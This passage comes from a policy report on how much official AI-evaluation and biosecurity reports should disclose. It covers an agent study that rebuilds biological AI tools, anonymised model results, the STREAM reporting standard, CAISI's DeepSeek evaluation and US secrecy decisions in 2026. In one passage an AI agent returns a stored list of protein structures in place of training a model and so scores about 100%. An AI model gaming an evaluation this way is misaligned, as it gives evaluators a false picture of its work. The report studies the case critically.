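The warnings did not enable al-Qaeda to carry out the idea. The first scientist it recruited could not obtain a dangerous strain and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree and had to abandon the laboratory when the American-led invasion began in October 2001.

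*Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* dates the start of the same programme to 2001 and presents it instead as an example of terrorists copying methods from scientific journals. The earlier date has better support because it comes from al-Qaeda's own messages. The difference matters to an editor because this version warns against printing protocols, while the other warns against telling people that a weapon is easy to make.

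The claim that AI makes such work "easy" was at level 1, with no technique in it, but it was exaggerated. Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and equipment and still failed to produce an effective biological weapon. A report that makes this claim may therefore both mislead a minister and encourage an attacker, problems that a modest, accurate sentence avoids.

### How much method description is safe to print

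Some developers of *biological AI tools*, programs trained on biological data for specialised jobs such as designing proteins, keep their code private and approve each user. These restrictions protect very little if an AI coding agent can rebuild the tool from a published description. UK AISI and SecureBio tested this in October 2026 (*ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026). They gave four agents either the abstract or the full text of a tool's scientific paper and asked them to build and train a working version. The agents had 12 hours, one graphics processor, suitable training data and no internet access. Each agent attempted three tools, three times with the abstract and three times with the full paper, for 72 attempts in all.

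The researchers measured each copy on one function of the original tool. A score of 100% means the copy did as well as the original on that measure. The table gives averages across the four agents.

| Tool | With the abstract | With the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecule designer, closed-source | 100.9% | 99.8% | $13 |
| Protein-sequence designer, open-source | 84.5% | 92.2% | $19 |
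| Protein-structure generator, open-source | No clear success | No clear success | $31 |

The results for the closed-source tool matter most for access controls, because its code was never public and all four agents matched it. However, this tool was the simplest of the three, and the measure only checked whether the molecules were chemically valid, not whether they were useful. The agents may also have remembered parts of the sequence designer from their training. An automated check found signs of this in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with 3 of 24 for the closed-source tool.

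A score alone can mislead. On the most complex tool, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it had returned a stored list of known protein structures instead of training a model to generate new ones. The best genuine attempt scored 60%, and its proteins were unusually uniform. The time limit may explain some of the failures, since the original developers' code scored 0% after 12 hours on the same hardware.

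Muthupandiyan and colleagues concluded that developers may need to be more cautious about what they publish. Their results suggest that cutting a paper down to its abstract would achieve little, because the full paper added only 7.7 percentage points for one tool and nothing for another. They did not test agents without the abstract, so the study can't show how much the abstract helped. They also tested only three ordinary tools, so the study can't show what would happen with a dangerous one.

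An official report usually describes a tool in a sentence or two, much less than an abstract, so a general account of what the tool does and how well it works is unlikely to reveal much of the method. It may still reveal that such a tool is feasible. A pointer to sensitive training data could be more dangerous, because an attacker would have to find the data, whereas the researchers gave it to their agents. The researchers also suggested looking further at controls on data.

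Muthupandiyan and colleagues also handled their own omission well. They did not name the closed-source tool, and they left out its publication date because that would have identified it. They explained in a footnote that they withheld the name because it was commercially sensitive, so readers do not have to wonder whether the tool is dangerous.

### The index behind the 23% figure

The claim that 23% of top biological AI tools have high misuse potential comes from the 2025 Global Risk Index by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The researchers found 1,131 tools, narrowed these to 367 that might have advanced capabilities, and assessed 57 (Zakaria, 2026, slides, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

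RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a page about the successor project, reports that the index rated 13 of the 57 tools (23%) "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they needed case-by-case follow-up. Over 60% of the Red tools, or at least eight, were open source.

The researchers published the categories they used, the number of tools in each band and the countries where developers work. Neither Zakaria's slides nor RAND's page names any of the 57 tools. For the successor project, RAND plans to put summaries on a public website and share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments.

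Leaving out the names was sensible. A list of the 13 tools that experts consider most worrying would save an attacker the work of finding them, which is the problem Bostrom described. The developers of those tools and the governments that oversee them need the names, but they can get them privately.

A report that repeats only the percentage leaves out safe information without becoming any safer. The researchers picked the 57 tools partly to cover different kinds of misuse, so the share that is dangerous could be lower in the wider group, but a reader may take 23% for the share of all advanced tools. The known Red tools make up only about 1% of the 1,131, although nobody scored the rest. Zakaria also shows that the assessment considered a tool's maturity and availability as well as its capabilities. She labels the top band "recommended action", which is a judgement about priorities, while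 "high misuse potential" sounds more like a measurement.

The figure will also soon be out of date, because most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. A better sentence would be "A 2025 index placed 13 of 57 selected tools in its highest band of concern." It is about as short and shows a minister how small the group is, but contains nothing an attacker could use.

### Three real sentences

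The table applies the six questions to three official statements, paraphrased here. In a level 2 statement in October 2026, AISI wrote that removing dangerous material from the training data of an open-weight protein model is an effective safeguard, but may not survive later changes to the model. In July it had reported, at level 3, that two named open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The third statement, from the February 2026 International AI Safety Report, is close to level 5 because it names a freely downloadable design tool that an attacker could use.

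| Question | Filtered protein models | Open-weight cyber models | Named design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add? | A test of a suspected weakness | A comparison of well-known models | No new fact, but it singles out one tool |
| Which attacker? | Someone able to retrain a model | Someone choosing a model to run privately | A biologist, or a novice with an AI agent |
| Which obstacle? | Doubt that the safeguard can fail | Some time spent trying out models | The search for a suitable tool |
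| An overlooked option? | Unlikely | Unlikely | Quite possibly |
| Who needs it? | Developers deciding whether to release a model | Organisations planning their defences | Very few readers of a general report |
| Is a vaguer wording enough? | For ministers, but not for developers | For ministers, but not for researchers | Yes |
| Decision | Print, without instructions | Print in full | Cut the name |

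The sentence about protein models is the hardest to judge. An attacker could learn from it that trying to remove the safeguard might work. But a developer who believed the safeguard was permanent might release a model that nobody could later recall, and that mistake would be worse. AISI's summary names the general kind of change without explaining how to make it, which is about the right amount of detail.

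The cyber comparison is easier to judge because the models are well known and an attacker could test them in an afternoon. Leaving out their names would protect nobody and would prevent outside researchers from checking the result.

The design tool fails on almost every question, and the index strengthens the case against naming it. More than a thousand tools exist, so choosing one takes knowledge and time, and a reader who finds a name in an official report needs less of both. The choice used to matter mainly to specialists, who could make it themselves. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents let less experienced researchers use biological tools, so the name is now useful to people who would have struggled to choose.

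### Does it matter what official reports print?

There is a good argument that cutting hazardous details from official reports deprives honest readers of useful information and adds almost no safety. Reviews cite public papers that anyone can read, and a capable state will usually know the dangerous facts already. Less capable groups have tended to fail for practical reasons. Al-Qaeda had scientific articles but lacked the strain, staff and money, which a policy report would not have supplied. Official reports are also long and dry, and an attacker looking for instructions would do better elsewhere.

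The opposing argument is that an official report is informative because of who wrote it. The internet is full of exaggerated claims about weapons, and an attacker can't easily tell which are true. A government institute that has tested the models, and may have seen classified evidence, removes some of that doubt when it says a particular route is a serious concern. Lewis and colleagues gave the example of Japan, to which the Geneva Protocol's public rejection of biological weapons suggested that Western powers thought them useful. Japan went on to develop and use them in the Second World War. As with al-Qaeda, it is hard to prove what would have happened otherwise.

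Bostrom pointed out that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Three of Zakaria's published slides are still marked "NOT CLEARED FOR PUBLIC RELEASE", although they contain only counts of tools, summaries of published research and general recommendations. Blacking out one word in a paragraph about weapons may attract more interest to it than leaving it out of the sentence entirely.

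Which argument is right depends on whether attackers mainly lack knowledge of what to try or the ability to do it. Past terrorist groups mostly seem to have lacked the ability, so the first argument fits the historical record better. AI agents could change that by making the work easier, and knowing which option to pursue would then become a larger part of what an attacker lacks. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, predicts that agents will increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole workflow, from reasoning and planning to laboratory automation.

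Even then, most sentences in official reports would remain harmless, including general warnings, scores, expert baselines and descriptions of harmless tests. The second argument applies mainly to sentences that help an attacker choose, by naming a tool, ranking the options or calling one easy. These sentences are few enough for an editor to check each one, and policymakers rarely need them.

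## Letting readers check secret tests and unnamed models

Readers lose almost nothing when a report omits the name of a dangerous design tool, but when an institute withholds the name of a model it tested, or the test itself, nobody outside can repeat the work or catch a mistake in it. UK AISI and CAISI have handled this problem differently, and outside researchers have proposed a way to give readers some assurance about material they can't see.

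### Colours, averages and names

In its May 2024 update, AISI identified five models only by colour. It gave no reason for hiding their names, although all five were already in public use. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that outsiders did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions.

Replacing the models' names with colours mattered most in the results on safeguards. Staff asked the models harmful questions from a private set, without trying to trick them, and the model called Green complied with up to 28% of the questions. Green's real name would have been useful to a school choosing a chatbot. It would also have been useful to someone hoping to misuse one, although that person could have identified Green by asking each model a few questions. UK AISI sent each developer detailed findings about its own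 model, so the company that made Green could act on them.

A better argument for anonymity is that a company expecting public embarrassment may offer less access to its models, or offer it later. UK AISI is not a regulator, and its staff have described part of their role as being a "constructive partner" to developers. The argument is plausible, but it hardly applies to the May 2024 exercise, because the institute could have tested models already on sale without the companies' cooperation.

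The Trends Report of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 unnamed systems. The case for leaving out the names is that comparisons could be unfair, because a model's score depends partly on elicitation, the work testers put into getting its best performance. Staff at the AI Security Institute wrote that they had to decide how much elicitation to do on each model in the time available, and that this affected how far they could compare results. If they spent two weeks on one company's model and two days on another's, a ranking would partly measure their own effort. A trend line through the best scores is less affected by such differences, though it will look too steep if the testers have become better at elicitation.

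According to UK AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, an expert needed about 40 times as much effort to get round the biological safeguards of one unnamed model as those of another released six months earlier. Naming the weaker model would have shown attackers which one to target, which makes this the most convincing use of anonymity in any of the institute's reports. Anonymity also spared the company pressure from customers. The institute could safely name a weak model once its developer had fixed or withdrawn it, and customers would then see which companies had been slow.

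In November 2024, US AISI (since renamed CAISI) and UK AISI published a joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which named the model and gave the identifier developers use to call that exact version (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Their second joint report, in December, covered OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Anthropic and OpenAI had both given the institutes access before release, so at least two companies were willing to cooperate without anonymity. This doesn't prove that every company would be, especially if the results were damaging.

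The institutes gave two different release dates for the upgraded Sonnet, 10 October and 22 October. The identifier contains the date 20241022, so readers can settle the question from the identifier alone.

The institutes warned that their reports "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". They had tuned the software around the models mainly for the two versions of Sonnet, which could have given those versions an advantage over OpenAI's models. They had also allowed every model the same number of attempts, whatever each attempt cost. A customer choosing between products would need a test that treated them all equally, but the institutes wanted to find out whether the new model was significantly more capable than those already available. Tuning the test for the new model made them less likely to miss a dangerous improvement.

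Once a report names a model, people will use the report to judge the company that made it. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, did so in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, writing that the results on biology and safeguards revealed "significant shortcomings", although the institutes had asked readers not to treat the findings as a sign of whether any system was safe. Anthropic could still answer the criticism because everyone knew which model it was about, which nobody could have done for an unnamed model like Green.

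### Mistakes that a reader can catch

The joint reports also gave the number of tasks, which lets readers check how much a percentage means. UK AISI reported that the new Sonnet solved 36% of apprentice-level hacking tasks and the older Sonnet 29%. There were 14 tasks, so the new model solved five and the old one four. UK AISI gave each model ten attempts at every task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so one lucky attempt could account for the difference.

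US AISI and UK AISI gave two different scores for o1 on the same apprentice cyber tasks. In their summary, o1 solved 46% of the tasks, the same share as the best older model. In the detailed results, o1 solved 36% of 13 tasks and Sonnet solved 46%. But a score of 36% is impossible on 13 tasks, since four successes would be 31%, five would be 38% and six would be 46%. Five out of 14 is 36%, so the figure may come from a slightly larger set. The error matters little for policy, but readers can find it only because the institutes published the number of tasks. They can't check the Trends Report's cyber averages this way.

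Readers can also check results on public tests. US AISI tested models on Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, and published the result for each task. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 in the November report and 14 in the December one. This was nominally the same model on the same tasks, so the difference gives a rough idea of how much a score can change for reasons unrelated to ability. Anyone with access to the model can run Cybench again to get a third score.

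In the November report, UK AISI compared models' results on 15 public hacking tasks and 32 private ones. The models did slightly worse on the private tasks, which could mean they had seen some of the public ones in training. UK AISI treated this result cautiously because there were few tasks, the two sets covered different things, and the reviewers who rated the tasks' difficulty knew which tasks were public. The comparison is still worth publishing because it gives readers some evidence about contamination (test material in a model's training data) without revealing any private task.

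The institutes were much less open about biology. US AISI published its results in both reports, while UK AISI wrote each time, without giving a reason, that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted this difference on the day the Sonnet report appeared. US AISI may have published its results partly because it had used a public set of questions about ordinary research, and so had little to protect.

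### UK AISI's answer on openness

The British government committed itself to openness at the start, writing in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that governments have a key role in providing "publicly accountable evaluations". It also argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Doing both is hard, since the public can't easily hold an institute to account for a test based on secrets.

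UK AISI has since said that it cannot release all its results because "they often contain sensitive material". It argued that the tests still give governments evidence for deciding when to intervene. When it published the Trends Report, it acknowledged that until then it had mainly shared results within government and with AI companies. It said it was telling the public more because of the pace of progress. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the findings are used in daily work with companies and security partners, and calls that work "visible proof" of Britain's commitment to responsible AI development.

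This is a good answer to anyone who wants to see the biology questions, but it doesn't explain why UK AISI hid the names of five public models, or whether the biology findings missing from the joint reports were dangerous, confidential or inconclusive. The private work with companies may well have made models safer, but "visible proof" is too strong a term for it, because the public sees averages that outsiders can't recalculate. UK AISI could partly fix this by listing the tests it has run on each released model, with a one-word reason for each result it has withheld.

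### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month gap

On 1 May 2026 CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it matched models only two months old. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. None of them tested whether the model could help with biological or chemical weapons, so a biosecurity official can't assume the eight-month lag applies there too.

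CAISI described two of the benchmarks as held out from developers. One is PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other is a semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, the ARC Prize Foundation's test of abstract reasoning. A few third parties may have seen the semi-private questions. CAISI also put together CTF-Archive-Diamond from 285 difficult hacking challenges on a platform built by Arizona State University, but did not list it as held out.

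The table gives CAISI's scores and the gaps calculated from them. A negative number means that DeepSeek was ahead.

| Benchmark | Who can see it | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | Points behind GPT-5.5 | Points behind Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Held out by CAISI | 44% | 78% | 60% | 34 | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Held out by its owner | 46% | 79% | 63% | 33 | 17 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | CAISI's own selection | 32% (estimate) | 71% | 46% | 39 | 14 |
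| SWE-Bench Verified | Not held out | 74% | 81% | 79% | 7 | 5 |
| FrontierScience | Not held out | 74% | 79% | 72% | 5 | −2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Not held out | 90% | 96% | 91% | 6 | 1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Not held out | 97% | 100% | 92% | 3 | −5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Not held out | 96% | 96% | 95% | 0 | −1 |
| SMT 2025 | Not held out | 96% | 99% | 94% | 3 | −2 |

On average, DeepSeek was 33.5 points behind GPT-5.5 on the two held-out tests and 4 points behind on the six tests at the bottom of the table. It was 16.5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the held-out tests and very slightly ahead on the other six. The obvious objection is that the American models have their largest lead on the tests that outsiders can't check.

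CAISI's method of combining the scores makes this more important. It gave each of the five domains equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its domain. Of the nine benchmarks in the table, the two held-out ones would then carry 30% of the weight, and CTF-Archive-Diamond another 20%. Half of the overall result would come from the three tests with the widest gaps, while the three mathematics tests shared 20% between them. (CAISI fitted its scale to 16 benchmarks and 35 models, so the true shares may be somewhat different.)

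The objection is only partly right. PortBench is the only one of the nine tests that nobody but the government can run. The ARC Prize Foundation could repeat the ARC-AGI-2 test, and other researchers could reconstruct CTF-Archive-Diamond if CAISI told them which challenges it had picked. Gaps of 33 and 39 points behind GPT-5.5 would remain without PortBench.

The 39-point gap has a different weakness. CAISI ran DeepSeek on only some of the hacking challenges and estimated the full score with a statistical model, without giving the number it had run. The model comes from the study of school exams. It assigns each AI model *i* an ability θ*ᵢ* and each question *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

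*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. CAISI converted the abilities to a points scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek got 800 points, Opus 4.6 got 999 and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so on any task Opus 4.6 had about three times DeepSeek's odds of success and GPT-5.5 had more than ten times. CAISI later used the same kind of scale for Kimi K3.

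This method assumes that one number can describe all of a model's abilities. DeepSeek doesn't fit that assumption, because it beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests but was 14 points behind it at hacking. "Eight months behind" is therefore an average for a model that is almost level in some subjects and far behind in others. A bank worried about hacking would learn more from the cyber row.

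CAISI defends private tests on the grounds that a developer can't train on them. If DeepSeek had trained on public tests, its scores would look much like these. But on SMT 2025, a mathematics test, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and DeepSeek 96%, and scores that close to 100% can't differ by much, whether or not a developer has trained on the test. GPT-5.5's odds of a correct answer were still about four times DeepSeek's (99 to 1 against 24 to 1), and the ratio on PortBench was about 4.5. The comparison is rough, because with so few wrong answers, one more or less would change the SMT ratio a lot. It still shows that the small gaps on public tests are not, by themselves, evidence of contamination.

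The SWE-Bench Verified result is more suspicious. Like PortBench, the test requires a model to work through a programming job in many steps, and scores aren't close to the ceiling. DeepSeek was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 34 on PortBench. Contamination could explain the smaller gap, but so could a difference in the kind of programming.

CAISI also wrote that it had committed to the whole set of benchmarks beforehand and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". Committing in advance prevents testers from trying twenty benchmarks and publishing only the nine that make a rival look bad. An evaluator could still choose in advance the kinds of task at which American models tend to excel. Readers also have to trust that the commitment existed, since CAISI didn't refer them to a dated public list. DeepSeek chose the benchmarks in its own report, so neither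 set came from a neutral party.

The politics around these evaluations are a reason for readers to want more evidence than usual. In September 2025 CAISI tested three earlier DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 public and private benchmarks. The announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that "American AI dominates". His enthusiasm doesn't show that the scientists distorted their results, and in the 2026 evaluation they did two things that people trying to rig a comparison probably wouldn't have done. They reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, to rule out errors in how they were running the model, and they reported that DeepSeek was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

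The fuller description of PortBench that CAISI promised would help, but an outsider would learn more by running the test. CAISI could let a university run it under supervision on a Chinese model and an American one, and publish whatever the university found. PortBench tests how well models rewrite programs, so nothing in it would be dangerous if it leaked. The only risk is that CAISI would have to replace it sooner.

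### What STREAM asks for

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. They wrote it mainly for AI companies, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and industry. STREAM measures only how well a report describes a test, so a report on a bad test can get full marks if the description is complete. They intended this, because readers need the description to see that the test is bad.

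The checklist has six parts:

- **Relevance to a threat.** Authors explain which danger the test relates to and which results would show that a model has, or lacks, a worrying ability. They also print an example question with an answer.
- **Construction and marking.** They give the number and type of questions, explain where the marking criteria came from, and report how well the markers agreed.
- **Elicitation.** They identify the exact model version, the safeguards that were on during the test and the methods they used to get the best out of the model.
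- **The model's performance.** They give averages, a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, along with results under other conditions.
- **A baseline.** They describe the people who took the test, how they recruited them and how they got them to try, or explain why they used no human baseline.
- **Interpretation.** They draw a conclusion, state what would prove it wrong, predict how models will do in the near future, and report how long they had to interpret the results before release. They also mention any notable disagreement.

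McCaslin and colleagues recognised that publishing some of this could create an information hazard. They allow authors to leave out a sensitive detail if they show it to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the report. Authors may use this exemption for any detail whose disclosure they reasonably believe would be against the public interest.

This is stricter than UK AISI's policy of publishing a selection, because someone outside the organisation has to see what is missing. Readers also learn from the report that a detail exists and that somebody has looked at it. The weak point is that a company could pick a friendly third party. To be useful, the third party's statement would have to cover whether the test was sound and whether the published summary was fair, not just confirm receipt of the material.

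McCaslin and colleagues suggest a government AI institute as the third party when a company reports its tests. An institute reporting its own tests needs a different third party, and a foreign counterpart with suitable clearance is the natural candidate. US AISI and UK AISI were well placed to do this for each other in 2024. A short statement from US AISI that it had read UK AISI's biology findings and thought the method sound would have given the public some assurance without revealing any results.

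### Two reports scored

The table below applies STREAM's main items to the chemistry and biology part of UK AISI's May 2024 update and to US AISI's biology results in the Sonnet report. Both came out before STREAM, so neither was written to meet it.

| STREAM item | UK AISI, May 2024 | US AISI, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger the test relates to | Partly: "a security context" | Partly: laboratory skills open to misuse |
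| Result that would rule a danger in or out | No | No |
| Example question and answer | No | Partly: none printed, but the question set is public |
| Number of questions | Yes: over 600 | Yes: 1,166 in five sets |
| Type of question and scoring | Yes: open answers, three grades | Yes: multiple choice, share correct |
| Check on the marking | Yes: agreement with human markers | Not needed for multiple choice |
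| Exact model version | No: colours | Yes |
| Safeguards on or off | No | No |
| Elicitation methods | No | Yes: software tools listed |
| Uncertainty and number of runs | Partly: five runs, some significance tests | Partly: error bars, no number of runs |
| Results under other conditions | No | Yes: with and without tools |
| Who the human experts were | Partly: qualifications, but not recruitment | Partly: PhD-level, no numbers |
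| Overall conclusion | Yes | Yes |
| What would prove it wrong | No | No |

If a "yes" counts as one point and a "partly" as half a point, UK AISI scores 5.5 out of 14 and US AISI scores 8 out of 13. The exact totals depend on some debatable judgments. UK AISI staff later filled a few of the gaps by publishing the marking instructions and explaining how they paid their experts.

UK AISI lost some points for leaving out details that could be dangerous to publish, such as a real example question, a precise account of the threat or the score that would cause alarm. STREAM would let the institute replace all of these with a third party's statement. But naming the models, saying whether their safeguards were on and describing how staff prompted them would have raised UK AISI's own score to 8.5 without teaching an attacker any biology. The institute could also have supplied a harmless example question,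 as it later did with its petunia task.

US AISI scored better, but it didn't necessarily learn more about how dangerous the model was. It used LAB-Bench, a public benchmark that covers routine work such as reading tables and handling DNA sequences. With software tools, Sonnet did slightly better than human experts on the sequence questions, but it did clearly worse on questions about laboratory protocols and cloning. US AISI acknowledged that it had not tested knowledge of biological weapons or help with other clearly risky activities. UK AISI had written its questions with security in mind, so its results were probably closer to what a biosecurity official wants to know. Reports on the most relevant tests will usually be the hardest to make transparent, so a reader who ranked institutes by STREAM score alone would reward them for testing safer subjects.

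STREAM doesn't cover evaluations like CAISI's of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although McCaslin and colleagues thought the standard would be easy to extend. If it were extended, the evaluation would do well on elicitation, since CAISI published its settings and the budget for each task, but badly on numbers. CAISI gave the size of only one of the nine benchmarks, and it put margins of error on the overall ratings but not on the individual scores. Without those figures, which would be harmless to publish, a reader can't tell from the table whether a 5-point gap on FrontierScience is more than noise.

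### What the institutes have agreed

The institutes could settle some of this through the international network they set up in November 2024. It began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

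Its members have practised testing models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an exercise that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes another that tested AI agents on fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led both exercises.

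The members published full reports on these exercises. Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* announced them in Japanese and English and linked to copies on the Singaporean institute's website. These reports are more open than most of what UK AISI publishes about its own tests. But their subjects were easier to report openly, because a question about whether a model follows the same rules in two languages rarely contains anything an attacker needs. The exercises show that experts from ten governments can agree on a public account of a test. They don't show whether those experts could do the same for a test involving biology.

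In February 2026 the network listed what its members agreed on. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results. They should describe each evaluation separately, include estimates of uncertainty and write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them. The members listed what to share and what to withhold as an open question. They thought the tension between sharing and withholding would matter less for harmless abilities, which is true but doesn't help with the difficult cases.

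The American account of the same statement had a different emphasis. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) called the consensus "preliminary" and said that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members that use the same statistics can still disagree about their purpose, and a country that sees evaluation as part of a contest with China may want to publish different results from one that doesn't.

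The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Several of its recommendations would have improved the reports above. The network advised evaluators to record the exact model version, document whether its safeguards were on, report results with a measure of uncertainty, and keep full logs of what the model did. It also endorsed preregistration, which it defined as approving the experiments and a draft report before work on the model begins. Preregistration would support a claim like CAISI's about choosing its benchmarks in advance only if evaluators also made the plan public, which the definition doesn't require.

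The network limited the guidance to existing tests that a computer can mark. It left out uplift studies, safeguard tests and tests of AI agents, so the guidance doesn't apply to UK AISI's study of novices writing protocols or to the cyber ranges. The network also left out how to interpret results, which is where readers of official reports most often go wrong. It recommended keeping questions private to prevent contamination, which was the easiest part of the problem to agree on.

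In a post published alongside the guidance, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as they can by default, and proposed sharing information with three audiences. The public would get enough to understand a result, trusted bodies such as other governments could see more sensitive material, and developers would get the details of any weakness in their models. If a dataset is too dangerous to release, evaluators would explain how they made and checked it, and could add invented examples. They would also disclose any relationship with the developer.

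The post gives an example of why public reports should include uncertainty. If a model gets 83 out of 100 questions right, its score on similar questions could plausibly be from 74% to 89%, so a rival that got 87 right might not be better. An institute could publish this range for a secret biology test without revealing the test's contents.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) described the Canadian post as "a case for maximum transparency", but it remains one member's view, not a rule of the network. UK AISI already divides its audiences in roughly this way, showing companies and allied governments much more than it shows the public. The public has no way to tell whether an institute is withholding the right information, but STREAM's third-party statement could provide one. For example, the Canadian or Japanese institute could read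 UK AISI's unpublished laboratory studies and state publicly whether they had a comparison group, roughly how many people took part, and whether the reason for withholding the rest was good.

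## Deciding not to publish: the United States in 2026

Most of the omissions discussed so far were in documents that a government had decided to publish. In 2026 the American government also had to decide whether to publish at all. It classified a test of models' cyber abilities, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, and refused to release a set of rules that it had not classified. The arguments for secrecy are much stronger for the test than for the rules.

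### What the order classified

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities and to determine the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models qualify.

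The second job was to design a voluntary framework for government review of models before release. Under it, a developer could ask whether a model was covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and help choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The order rules out any reading that would make the review compulsory.

The word "classified" appears only in the first job, and readers disagree about what it covers. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) treats both the benchmark and the threshold as classified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy, which later sued to obtain the framework, argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that only the benchmarking method is classified. Axios' reading is probably safer, because the threshold is presumably a score on the benchmark, and publishing it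 would reveal part of how the test works. Axios and Protect Democracy agree that the order did not classify the framework.

The order also covers only cyber. James Sanders, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed this out in *Noteworthy* (2026), the center's set of comments on the order, and gave biology as an example of what it leaves out. The order did not require CAISI to withhold any result on biology or chemistry.

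### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week later, on 9 June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on the models it reviewed. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the *Journal* relied on unnamed sources and described a pause while the agencies implemented the order. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI would continue to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, so the public had no official account of the halt's scope or duration.

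CAISI had never published most of its work. In May, NIST announced that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. At least four reports were public by the end of that month: two on joint tests with UK AISI in late 2024, and two on DeepSeek's models, in September 2025 and May 2026. The DeepSeek reports may not count towards the 40, because NIST gave the figure while describing its agreements with developers. But if these four were the only public reports and each counts as one evaluation, more than nine in ten evaluations had stayed private before anyone ordered a halt.

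This was partly because of how the centre got access. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The halt therefore stopped a small number of reports, though outsiders had few other ways to learn what the centre was finding.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers and the companies and institutes that build benchmarks. He also valued CAISI's public comparisons of Chinese and American models, which had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. He accepted that the NSA should have a role and asked the administration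 to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

CAISI and UK AISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, about six weeks after the reported halt, so the halt was either partial or no longer fully in force. Officials may have made an exception because the model was Chinese, because the British were joint authors, or because Moonshot was about to release the weights and companies needed a warning. No public explanation settles which. Budd's letter may have helped, but the timing alone is very weak evidence of that.

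The text of the July assessment also gave only an average score for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models," whereas CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro had given scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 by name. A reader of the July text could learn how far behind Kimi K3 was, but not which American model was the most dangerous.

### The rules that stayed private

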